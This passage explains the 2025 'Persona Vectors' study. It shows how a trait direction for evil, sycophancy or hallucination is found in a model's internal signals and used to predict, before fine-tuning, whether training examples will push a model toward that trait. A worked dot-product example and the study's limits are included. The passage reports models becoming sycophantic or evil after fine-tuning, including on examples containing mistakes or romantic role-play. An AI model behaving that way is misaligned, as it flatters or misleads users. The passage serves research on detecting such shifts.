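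The auditing teams were explaining an existing model. In *Persona Vectors*, also from 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues used internal signals to forecast what fine-tuning would do. They studied three traits they called evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). For each trait, they instructed a chatbot to show it, then to avoid it, and averaged its internal signals in each case. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector v, a direction in the network's signals associated with the trait.

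To judge a set of fine-tuning examples, they compared each example's answer with the one that the model would have given by itself:

projection difference = average of (signals for the example's answer − signals for the model's own answer) · v

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a network has two signals and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the example's answer produces the signals (3, 1), it scores 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the model's own answer produces (1, 0.5), it scores 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0. The example's answer scores 1.6 higher, so the example would pull the model towards the trait.

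Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbots, a Qwen model with seven billion weights and a Llama model with eight billion, on many sets of examples. Some sets showed a trait openly. Others contained only mistakes, for instance in medical advice, code or mathematics, and several of these also made the models more evil or sycophantic. The projection difference, calculated before fine-tuning, predicted well how strongly a model would show the trait afterwards. How far fine-tuning had moved a model's signals along a persona vector also correlated with how strongly it showed the trait, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97.

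The method picked out some examples from real users' chats that another language model, checking for the trait, had judged harmless. Some requests for romantic role-play pushed the models towards sycophancy. In this case, looking inside gave information that reading the training data did not. The data were still needed because the calculation starts from the examples, which may score differently in another model. Skinner would have rejected a measurement of thirst that he could not get independently of the drinking. A persona vector meets his requirement because a researcher can compute it before the model has behaved in the new way.

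The evidence is limited because the models were small, another language model scored the traits, and the three traits tended to rise together. The vector for one trait therefore also correlated with the outcome for another, at 0.34 to 0.86, so the vectors may partly detect a general worsening in behavior. The method also covers only traits that someone has described beforehand.
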